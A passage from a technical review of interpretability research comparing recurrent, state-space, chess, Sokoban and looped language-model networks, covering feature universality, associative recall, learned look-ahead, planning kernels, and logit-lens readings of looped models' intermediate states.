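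This agrees with earlier results from GPT models, but it can't show that the last token got its information directly from the subject. The intervention also alters every token in between, any of which could have relayed that information. Sharma and colleagues therefore make no strong claim about the last token's role.

Mamba's recurrent part is linear and allows exact subtraction, but its convolution, which has no loop, prevents it, so the loop alone does not explain this failure. An LSTM would be harder still, because its state update is nonlinear and leaves no exact share to subtract.

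### Features common to both architectures

If a transformer and Mamba represent text in similar ways, knowledge about one may apply to the other even where a method does not. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured this similarity by comparing the features that sparse autoencoders find in a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Both models were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

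They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. Then they ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. To judge the result, they repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and with a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

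| Pythia's features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia | 0.76 |
| A second set of features of the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the random initialization. Individual neurons barely matched between the two models. Features tended to appear at the same relative depth in both, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one near Mamba's layer 10. Repeating the experiment with RWKV supported the same conclusion.

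The small gap between 0.74 and 0.76 may understate how much Mamba differs from Pythia, since Mamba's 24 layers gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches as the second Pythia did. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark, and any language model has that information from the start. Correlations for more complex features were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, although Wang and colleagues point out that two features can share a theme and still respond with different strength to particular examples.

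The autoencoders take the residual stream as input, not the recurrent state, so the high scores don't show whether Mamba's state contains anything like the onion codes in small GRUs. Those codes store a token's position in the magnitude of the token's vector.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind induction, the copying that lets a model predict "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. In a transformer, an attention head in one layer records at the position of "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer uses this information to locate "Sally" and copy it.

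In Mamba, patching showed that the state in layer 17 matters most. The convolution there combines "Aunt" and "Sally" and writes them into the state at the token after "Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, the model retrieves the stored pair. Wang and colleagues regard this as the same algorithm that the transformer uses, with the convolution and the state doing what the two attention heads do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token delay in a larger Mamba on a different task, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model, but neither group could explain its purpose.

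### Storing pairs and retrieving them

Two networks with equal accuracy can use different mechanisms, and two networks can seem different only because an investigator checked the wrong place. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems with associative recall in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. In this task, the network reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a key such as "C", and must answer "3". The researchers trained small models of several architectures on lists of 32 pairs.

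To locate the mechanism, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key with a different one, which ruined the answer, and then restored a single vector between the first and second layers. In a model that uses induction, the first layer has already copied the key to the position of its value, so restoring the vector at that position should repair the answer. In a model that completes the lookup in its first layer, the answer is already at the final key, which they call the query, so restoring the vector there should repair it.

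| Probability of the right answer | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

These figures are for the largest models they trained. Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is a recurrent network with a linear update. The table suggests a clean division, in which the first two models use induction and Mamba and DeltaNet use a different method.

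Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, but within one layer, where a test between layers can't detect it. When they retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions, it could not learn the task unless the convolution reached at least one token back. They then patched inside the first layer. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some extent, the convolution had moved the key's information to the next key, the same one-token delay as before, so that "C" was available at "F". The state then stored the pair and supplied the value when "C" came up again.

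They also made the task harder for a convolution by generating strings from a grammar, so that related items could be any distance apart. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture on this task. It could now also learn without its convolution, reaching 93.4%. When it did, restoring the value's position did repair most of the answer. The retrained Mamba used a transformer's two-layer method, although it was as recurrent as before.

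These were small networks on artificial tasks, but the last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a recurrent network must learn a recurrent solution. The convolution and the task determined which mechanism the network learned. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* and *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) continue research on the task.

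## Planning in a chess network and in a recurrent Sokoban player

A transformer or Mamba needs only a layer or two to look up a stored value. Planning should take more steps, because the value of a move can depend on what happens several moves later. If recurrence affects interpretability, the effect should therefore show up in planning.

Researchers have found plans inside a feedforward network that plays chess and a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can explain the Sokoban plans in much more detail. One reason is that the recurrent network repeats the same computation, although the networks also differ in other ways.

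### A future move inside a single pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a vector for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token.

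The network plays far better than most amateurs. It could do this by applying rules of thumb to the current position or by working out which moves will follow, which is called look-ahead. To distinguish the two, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a much smaller one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Black's reply counts as the second move, so h4 is the target square of the third.

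They then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that hardly affected the smaller network's output, since a rule of thumb would probably miss them too. They then copied the vector for one square at one layer from the run on the changed position into the run on the original. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, replacing the vector for h4 should affect its output, even though it only has to choose the knight move.

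At layer 10, Jenner and colleagues replaced the vector for the third move's target square, which lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.) For each puzzle, they also recorded the largest effect among the 61 squares that had no special role. This averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

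The important square changed from layer to layer. It was the square where the positions differed in early layers, the target of the third move in middle layers, and the target of the first move in late layers. The middle stage is the evidence for look-ahead. The early and late stages are unsurprising, because the change enters at one square and the network computes a move's score from that move's own squares.

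### Attention between present and future moves

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

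Another 78 heads, across all 15 layers, have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading that move's target square, while still letting them represent the move. This should hide the consequences of the move, such as the checkmate. In puzzles with more than three moves, it lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

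Finally, they trained a probe that takes the first move's target square and predicts the third move's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments give good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, but its algorithm remains largely unknown. The results come from puzzles selected to require look-ahead. In 83% of these puzzles, the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

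*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead experiments on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or other learned preferences override it. The paper argues that other preferences override it. If so, finding the right line inside the network isn't enough to predict its move.

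### Three layers, run three times

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8-by-8 grid of squares inside the outer walls.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban through rewards alone, with no built-in search or explicit model of what each move does. Each layer is an LSTM whose hidden state is a grid matching the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The layer updates each square from the small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This is convolution, which many feedforward networks also use.

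The best-studied version has three layers and runs them in order three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick. This loop over depth gives the network nine layers of computation per move with only three sets of weights. The network also loops over time, because it keeps its hidden state for the next move.

This network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward residual network. When Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still at the start of a level, giving them more ticks on an unchanged board, the networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A network that does better when given more time but no new information behaves as if it were planning, but the result doesn't show what happens during the extra ticks.

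### Reading a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans. For every square, one probe predicted whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction, and another predicted from which direction the player would next step onto it. Each probe used only the numbers the network stored at that square, yet did far better than probes trained on the board. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores this information at the square it describes.

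When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The routes became more accurate over 15 extra ticks while the player stood still.

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the player along the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When they tried to redirect a box instead, the rate was 56% to 81%. Adding random vectors of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

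Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on their own 1.29-million-parameter network, using standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Using it to change a push worked 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. The probe for the player's own movements also predicted fairly well, but using it to change the player's action worked only 7% of the time on average.

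Recurrence complicates such interventions. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues had to reapply part of their intervention at every step. Leela chooses a move in one forward pass, so a patched vector does not have to be reapplied.

### What happens during extra thinking steps

The loop also lets researchers hold the board fixed, run the network for longer and watch the plan change. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these extra "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, though it declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The plans their probe recovered became longer and more accurate. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early.

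The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable times. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles. Together these results are strong evidence that the circles give the network time to plan, though some are probably accidental.

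The 2024 study could not find a mechanism that compares competing plans. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating and evaluating several plans. The next study examined the weights directly and did find competition between routes.

### Maps of future pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and each of these, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a channel. The three layers therefore have 96 channels. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Other channels represent the other directions, the player's movements or several directions together.

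The researchers call these 59 channels path channels. When they erased what the path channels carried from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

Changing the box channels directly also steered the network slightly more reliably than using the best earlier probe, with a success rate of 86.3% compared with 82.5%. For the player's movements, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

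Knowing what the channels stand for makes the weights between them readable. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that specifies how neighbouring squares affect one another. Many kernels between path channels simply move activity one square along a route, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. If we leave out the gates and consider a single row of the board, the rule for "push right" at position x is roughly

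R(x) ← S[c R(x) + a R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) − d D(x) + E(x)]

Here R(x) is the activity for "push right" and D(x) the activity for "push down" on the same square. The term with a extends a route forwards, the term with b extends it backwards, and the term with c keeps what is already there. The term with d makes the two directions compete. E(x) depends on the board and is positive near boxes and targets but negative at walls. S bounds the result. Other, weaker kernels let a route turn a corner.

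### One plan on a small grid

A simplified example shows how this rule can find a route and abandon a bad one. The board has columns a to f and rows 1 to 6, numbered from the top. The box is at b2, the target is at d6, and there are walls at f2, b3 and c6. The other squares are open, so the player can walk around the box. The correct plan is to push the box right twice, to d2, and then down four times.

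Suppose that each update extends a route by one square. The table follows only the two directions that matter and omits weaker activity elsewhere.

| Update | "Push right" is active at | "Push down" is active at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b2 | d5 |
| 2 | b2, c2 | d5, d4 |
| 3 | b2, c2, d2 | d5, d4, d3 |
| 4 | b2, c2, d2, e2 | d5, d4, d3 |
| 5 | b2, c2, d2, e2 (negative at f2) | d5, d4, d3 |
| 6 | b2, c2, d2 | d5, d4, d3 |
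| 7 | b2, c2 | d5, d4, d3, d2 |

One route grows forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. In the backward route, activity at d5 means a box there should go down onto the target, so the next square to find is the one from which a box could reach d5.

At update 4, the backward route could extend to d2, but "push right" is already strong there and suppresses "push down". The forward route continues to e2, and at update 5 it reaches the wall at f2, which produces a negative value. The backward kernel carries this value back along the route, cancelling "push right" at e2 and then at d2. "Push down" can then replace it at d2, which connects the two routes. "Push down" at d2 also supports "push right" at c2 through a turn kernel, which keeps the first part of the plan from being cancelled too.

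The Sokoban network does not need a separate procedure for backtracking, because the same kernel spreads positive activity backwards from a target and negative activity backwards from a wall.

The real network handles a more complicated case in much the same way. In a 20-by-20 level, its backward route from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and hit a wall. Negative activity then travelled back along this route, and the other branch became active and connected with the route from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that ran through the wall.

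They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening 85% of the time in channels for pushes far in the future, but only 49% of the time in channels for pushes within about ten steps. The lower figure isn't surprising, since negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

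Taufeeque and colleagues tested that competition on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Predictions from the repeated rule

The rule also explains why the network usually chooses short routes. A short route connects first and suppresses the others, and the network doesn't seem to store the length of a route anywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the network with two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

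A second test changed the network's weights. The network can run on larger boards if a simple probe replaces its final layers, but it failed on zigzag mazes bigger than 15 by 15 because activity faded along the route. Multiplying the hidden state's update kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzag mazes up to 25 by 25.

Such a small change can matter a lot on long routes because the effect of a recurrent weight compounds. Larger increases could make the activity chaotic, so the rule doesn't work at every strength.

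These tests are stronger evidence than a readable plan alone, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to produce behaviour the network had not shown before. They also found path channels, extension kernels and competition in four more networks trained from different random starts.

The explanation is still partial. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels. They can't say when the network will leave one box and move another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan.

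### How much the loop accounts for

The chess experiments found that the network chooses a move in stages. A future move matters in the middle layers, a head in layer 12 carries information about it to the present move, and later layers choose the move to play. Each layer has its own weights, so understanding that head doesn't explain any other. The network has 78 separate heads that follow the moves of three kinds of piece. Cruz reports similar mechanisms for moves at different distances in the future, which might shorten the explanation, but an investigator still has to find them in each layer.

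The Sokoban network uses the same extension kernels at every tick and every move, so researchers need to identify each one only once. They could therefore infer a rule from the weights, run the network and check whether plans grew as expected. In this respect, recurrence made the explanation shorter, as the fixed update did for ARC's running maximum.

Several other differences also favour the Sokoban network.

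| | Chess network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 1.29 million |
| Layers run per move | 15, each with its own weights | 3, run three times |
| Movement between squares | Attention between any two squares | Mostly from neighbouring squares |
| What a plan contains | Moves by two opponents | Routes for a player and boxes |

The chess network is about 85 times larger than the Sokoban network. A route in a maze is also easier to draw than a chess variation, in which the opponent may reply in several ways. Research effort differs too, since Jenner and colleagues aimed to show that look-ahead exists, while the Sokoban researchers built on one another's probes and eventually interpreted the weights.

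Convolution may matter as much as recurrence in making the Sokoban player easy to interpret. It keeps the hidden state in the shape of the board, so each channel can be read as a map of the board, and it applies the same kernel to every square. A feedforward convolutional network would have both advantages. The chess network also keeps a vector for each square, which Jenner and colleagues relied on throughout, but its attention can carry information across the board in one layer. The Sokoban player's plan is easier to follow because it can mostly grow only one square at a time.

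The repeated ticks aren't essential for good play either. Guez and colleagues trained a version with nine different layers that ran once per move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for three layers run three times per move. The nine-layer version still carried its state from move to move, so it was not a feedforward network.

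A feedforward network trained on Sokoban would be a much better comparison for the recurrent player than one trained on chess, and both Sokoban teams have examined one. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a residual network, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that theirs has a plan representation that affects its actions. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to form a plan in Sokoban. Neither team traced how its residual network builds the plan. If the layers contained similar extension kernels, researchers could measure how much more work it takes to find the rule in each layer than to find it once in a recurrent network.

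## Reading the intermediate steps of looped language models

The Sokoban network ran its three layers three times before each move, and researchers could draw its plan on the board after every run. A looped language model also repeats a block of layers before it produces an output. Researchers can't draw its states on a board, but every language model has an output head, the last part of the network, which turns a state into scores for possible next tokens. If the head also works on earlier states, researchers can use it to read what the model would have output after each repetition.

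The head does work at the end of each repetition, but the readings have shown little that resembles step-by-step reasoning. The clearest hidden steps have come from models that feed a vector back in place of a written word. (Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that OpenAI's latest model has a loop over depth, which the next section takes up.)

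### How the loop is built

Huginn is a model with 3.5 billion parameters, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built from three groups of layers:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The prelude P has two layers and turns the input tokens x into vectors e. The recurrent block R has four layers and updates a state s, which starts as random noise. After r repetitions, the two layers of the coda C turn the state into probabilities p for the next token. Huginn has eight layers of weights, but with 32 repetitions a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

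The block receives e again at every repetition, which the developers call input injection. During training, the number of repetitions, r, was random for each sequence and averaged 32. Anyone who runs the trained model can choose r.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which has neither a prelude nor a coda. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 24 layers up to four times. The larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Its developers made it by doubling the smaller stack and training it further, according to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026). The prompt enters Ouro only once, as the starting state.

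Ouro predicts the next token after every loop, and training penalises errors in every prediction. After each loop, an exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first three loops, the chance of having stopped is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 by the second loop and 0.8 by the third. The model stops once this cumulative chance reaches a threshold that the user sets, so a threshold of 0.5 gives two loops and a threshold of 0.7 gives three. In the last stage of training, the gate learned to continue only where another loop noticeably improved the prediction.

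The 20-billion-parameter model in *Loop the Loopies!* instead runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, so three layers would run in the order 1-1-2-2-3-3. This seems less convenient for interpretability because the state reaches the end of the stack only once, whereas in Huginn and Ouro every repetition ends at a point from which the model could have produced its output.

### Translating a state into words

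The logit lens normalises an intermediate state and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector for "6" is (1, 0) and the vector for "7" is (0, 1), a state of (2, 3) gives "6" a score of 2 and "7" a score of 3, so "7" has rank 1. Researchers also tried the logit lens on Mamba.

Applying the output head to a middle layer's state in an ordinary transformer treats that state as if it were the last layer's, although training never connected the middle layer directly to the head. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) points out that a looped model needs no such approximation at the end of a repetition. In this respect, a looped model is easier to read than a feedforward transformer.

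Ouro's own head also seems to miss little of the information about the answer in the model's states. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, had the 2.6-billion-parameter version evaluate logical circuits with two possible answers. After four loops, the head was right 64.2% of the time, and a linear probe trained on the same states was right 67.4% of the time. They couldn't make the comparison for Huginn because it did too poorly on their tasks.

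The positions inside the repeated block are harder to read. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn after every layer while it did one-digit arithmetic, such as (9 + 8) × 2. Their instructions and examples made it answer at once, so any intermediate steps had to stay inside the network. They ran the block 16 times and read each state with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers before the output matrix.

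In feedforward language models, the logit lens usually finds a rough guess in the early layers, which later layers refine smoothly. In Huginn, the rank of the eventual answer jumped up and down with every repetition of the looped block. After the first three layers of the block, a large share of the logit lens's outputs were numbers. After the fourth, it gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". The coda lens gave words such as "clarification" after the first layer and almost only numbers after the fourth.

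The same state could look like arithmetic or nonsense depending on the lens. The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output, which would explain why the coda lens suits that layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that this output may look unusual because both the coda and the next repetition have to use it. Someone who applied only the logit lens, and only to the fourth layer's output, could wrongly conclude that the loop's state had no readable content.

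### Looking for the intermediate result

Lu and colleagues then looked for a hidden chain of thought. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should represent 6 before it represents 7. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits, then tracked the ranks of both results at the layer that each lens decoded best.

Both numbers climbed quickly in the first few repetitions, and on average the final answer stayed ahead of the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues found no sign that the intermediate result came first. They also report that the two swapped places around the sixth repetition in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with the average. They suggest that Huginn might be re-evaluating the final answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

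The order of the two numbers is weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of questions correctly, so it may not have had a reliable procedure for the lenses to find. Lu and colleagues also applied the lenses only at the last token, where they would miss a product computed at an earlier token. Nobody patched the states to test which ones the answer depended on. Lu and colleagues say that their tools could have missed a subtler chain of thought.

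A test on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, also supports their doubts. Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, and 256 repetitions did no better. When it wrote out its steps, it reached 24.9% under strict marking. Huginn apparently does little multi-step arithmetic without writing it out, so there may have been few hidden steps to read.

Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight looped models. For each token of an answer, they recorded the first repetition after which the head's top prediction stayed the same. In six of the models, including all four versions of Ouro, the prediction settled after the first repetition for 76% to 89% of tokens. In Huginn, it had settled for only 33% of tokens after the first repetition, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 repetitions.

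A written answer contains many easy tokens, so the hard ones could settle late without changing the average much. The early figures therefore don't show that one pass is enough for reasoning. Still, the top choice switched about as often on harder problems from the MATH benchmark as on easier ones. On arithmetic, however, Huginn's switches increased from 1.3 per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit ones.

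Zhu and colleagues say that Ouro's intermediate steps agree with its final outputs better than written chains of thought do. But agreement alone is a poor test of a reasoning trace, because a model that fixed its answer in the first loop would show the same answer in every later one. The exit gate is also a poor guide to when the answer becomes fixed. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, the gate signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top choice had stopped changing.

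More loops can also make the reading less accurate. The smaller base Ouro model predicted the tokens of MATH prompts best near four loops, the depth it was trained at, and its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth. Versions with extra training in reasoning mostly did best after the first or second loop. The last state is therefore not always the best one to read, even though the model's output comes from it.

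### The stages of a feedforward model, repeated

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers inside the loop with those of feedforward transformers. It covers Huginn, the smaller Ouro model, a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use a loop, and the Parcae family, which was trained with a loop from the start.

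Earlier research had divided a feedforward transformer's layers into stages. Roughly, the model first mixes information between tokens, then forms a general representation of the text, and finally refines its prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured each stage separately.

They measured mixing as the entropy of each token's attention weights, divided by the maximum possible entropy. With four tokens to attend to, weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) score 0, equal weights score 1, and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) scores 0.5. For the general representation, they trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice science questions. For refinement, they used the logit lens to choose among the same answers.

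The repeated block tended to go through all the stages of a feedforward model at every repetition. Ouro's pattern of mixing resembled that of Llama models, although its developers had trained it with a loop from the start. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones.

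Huginn was the exception, with a pattern of mixing unlike that of any feedforward model the researchers knew. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the extremely large activations that seem to cause the stages in other models. When they disabled the part of a feedforward model that produces these activations, its stages changed too, which supports this explanation.

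In Ouro, accuracy through the logit lens falls and then recovers within each loop after the first. A steady rise would be surprising given how looping works in this model. The output head can decode the state at the end of one loop, but the early layers of the next loop turn it back into something less like a prediction, and the later layers make it decodable again.

The repeated stages suggest that knowledge of feedforward layers carries over to looped models, and that a description of one repetition covers much of the others. But the measures are coarse. Two layers can spread their attention equally widely and copy entirely different information, so matching curves don't show that the layers use the same circuit.

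### Whether the state settles

How well one repetition represents the rest depends on whether the state stops changing. The fixed points that explained the sentiment LSTM applied to a network moving from word to word under a neutral input. In a looped model, the input is constant by design because the prompt stays the same while the block repeats.

Suppose a looped block has two layers, where the first adds the input e to the state and the second halves the result. With e = 3 and a starting state of 0, the state is 3 after the first layer and 1.5 after the second. The next repetition gives 4.5 and 2.25, and the one after that gives 5.25 and 2.625. The values approach 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state ends up alternating between the two.

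Blayney and colleagues proved that whenever the block as a whole reaches a fixed point, every layer in it does too, and each layer's attention pattern stops changing. In their measurements, Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting through 128 loops. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn did not converge and did something else, such as circling in an orbit.

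Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also say in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that Huginn's states approach fixed points and Ouro's don't. They cite a test that uses the keys and values through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. A looped model normally stores a separate set of these for each repetition. If the states have settled, the set from the last repetition should work for every repetition. Keeping only that set hardly affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapsed.

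Olszowiec and colleagues got a less tidy result. They counted a token as settled if its state moved less than a quarter as far in the last steps as in the first ones.

| Model | Prompt enters | Repetitions in training | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Every time | Random, 32 on average | 98–100% |
| Parcae, 1.3 billion parameters | Every time | Random, 8 on average | 98–100% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | Once | 4 | 93–96% |
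| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | Once | 4 | 10–19% |

By this measure, the larger Ouro mostly settles, but six loops are too few to tell whether its state is converging or only slowing down. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, for example, shrink to a fifth of their original length, yet a state that continued this way would eventually travel any distance. The evidence that Ouro has no fixed point is also strongest for the smaller version, the one Blayney and colleagues followed for 128 loops.

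### Why some loops converge

Huang and colleagues attribute convergence to how a model is trained. They trained models with Huginn's design at a fixed depth of five repetitions. The usual method, which sends the error signal back through every repetition, did not produce good fixed points, and running these models for 64 repetitions raised perplexity by over 25%. When the error signal went back through only the last two repetitions, perplexity rose by at most 2%. Varying the number of repetitions randomly during training also helped, because the model then had to predict well from states that had almost settled.

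Blayney and colleagues emphasise the architecture. They tested networks with random weights, and none was stable unless the input entered at every repetition. Networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps were unstable even then. They also trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in the factor by which the state carries over from one repetition to the next. With a factor of 0.25, the layers kept the same pattern of mixing far beyond the training depth, but with a factor of 1 the pattern drifted.

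These explanations are compatible, since each team changed one thing and saw an effect. Ouro and Huginn differ in both architecture and training, so comparing the released models can't show which matters more.

### What a fixed point reveals and conceals

A settled state lets an interpreter replace a long run with a short analysis. One set of attention patterns describes all the later repetitions. The effect of a small change in the input on the final state also has a compact formula:

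(I − J)⁻¹ B

Here J is the Jacobian of one repetition at the fixed point, I is the identity matrix, and B describes the immediate effect of the input on the state. In the two-layer example, J and B are both 0.5, so the total effect is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1. Adding up the effects from each repetition gives the same result, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … approaches 1. Huang and colleagues use this formula to train weights, but it also gives the sum over all paths that attribution graphs rely on. The sum converges because the loop shrinks disturbances. Ouro has no fixed point, so an investigator would have to multiply the Jacobians of the separate loops.

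Olszowiec and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Reid in which a Jacobian-based lens failed at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked for only about two repetitions in Huginn.

The endpoint also doesn't show how the model got there. In the two-layer example, starting states of 0 and 100 lead to the same final values, so nobody could tell from the endpoint where the run began. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the final state directly from the prompt, then ran the original block once. This system scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower on average across benchmarks. Most of what the model needed from the prompt was evidently available without the intermediate states. Reading only the endpoint would miss any reasoning those states contained.

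Huang and colleagues found that Huginn's tokens settle at different depths, and that a later token can settle before an earlier one, so there is no single repetition at which a whole text is ready to be read.

Convergence also complicates interventions. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting states of several models. Noise fifty times as large as the state had little effect on the models that receive the prompt at every repetition, while noise four times as large reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ouro, because its starting state is the prompt itself, whereas the other models start from noise anyway. But it suggests that activation patching could mislead researchers. If patching a state in Huginn makes no difference, the later repetitions may have undone the change, much as the Sokoban network recovered from a poor plan.

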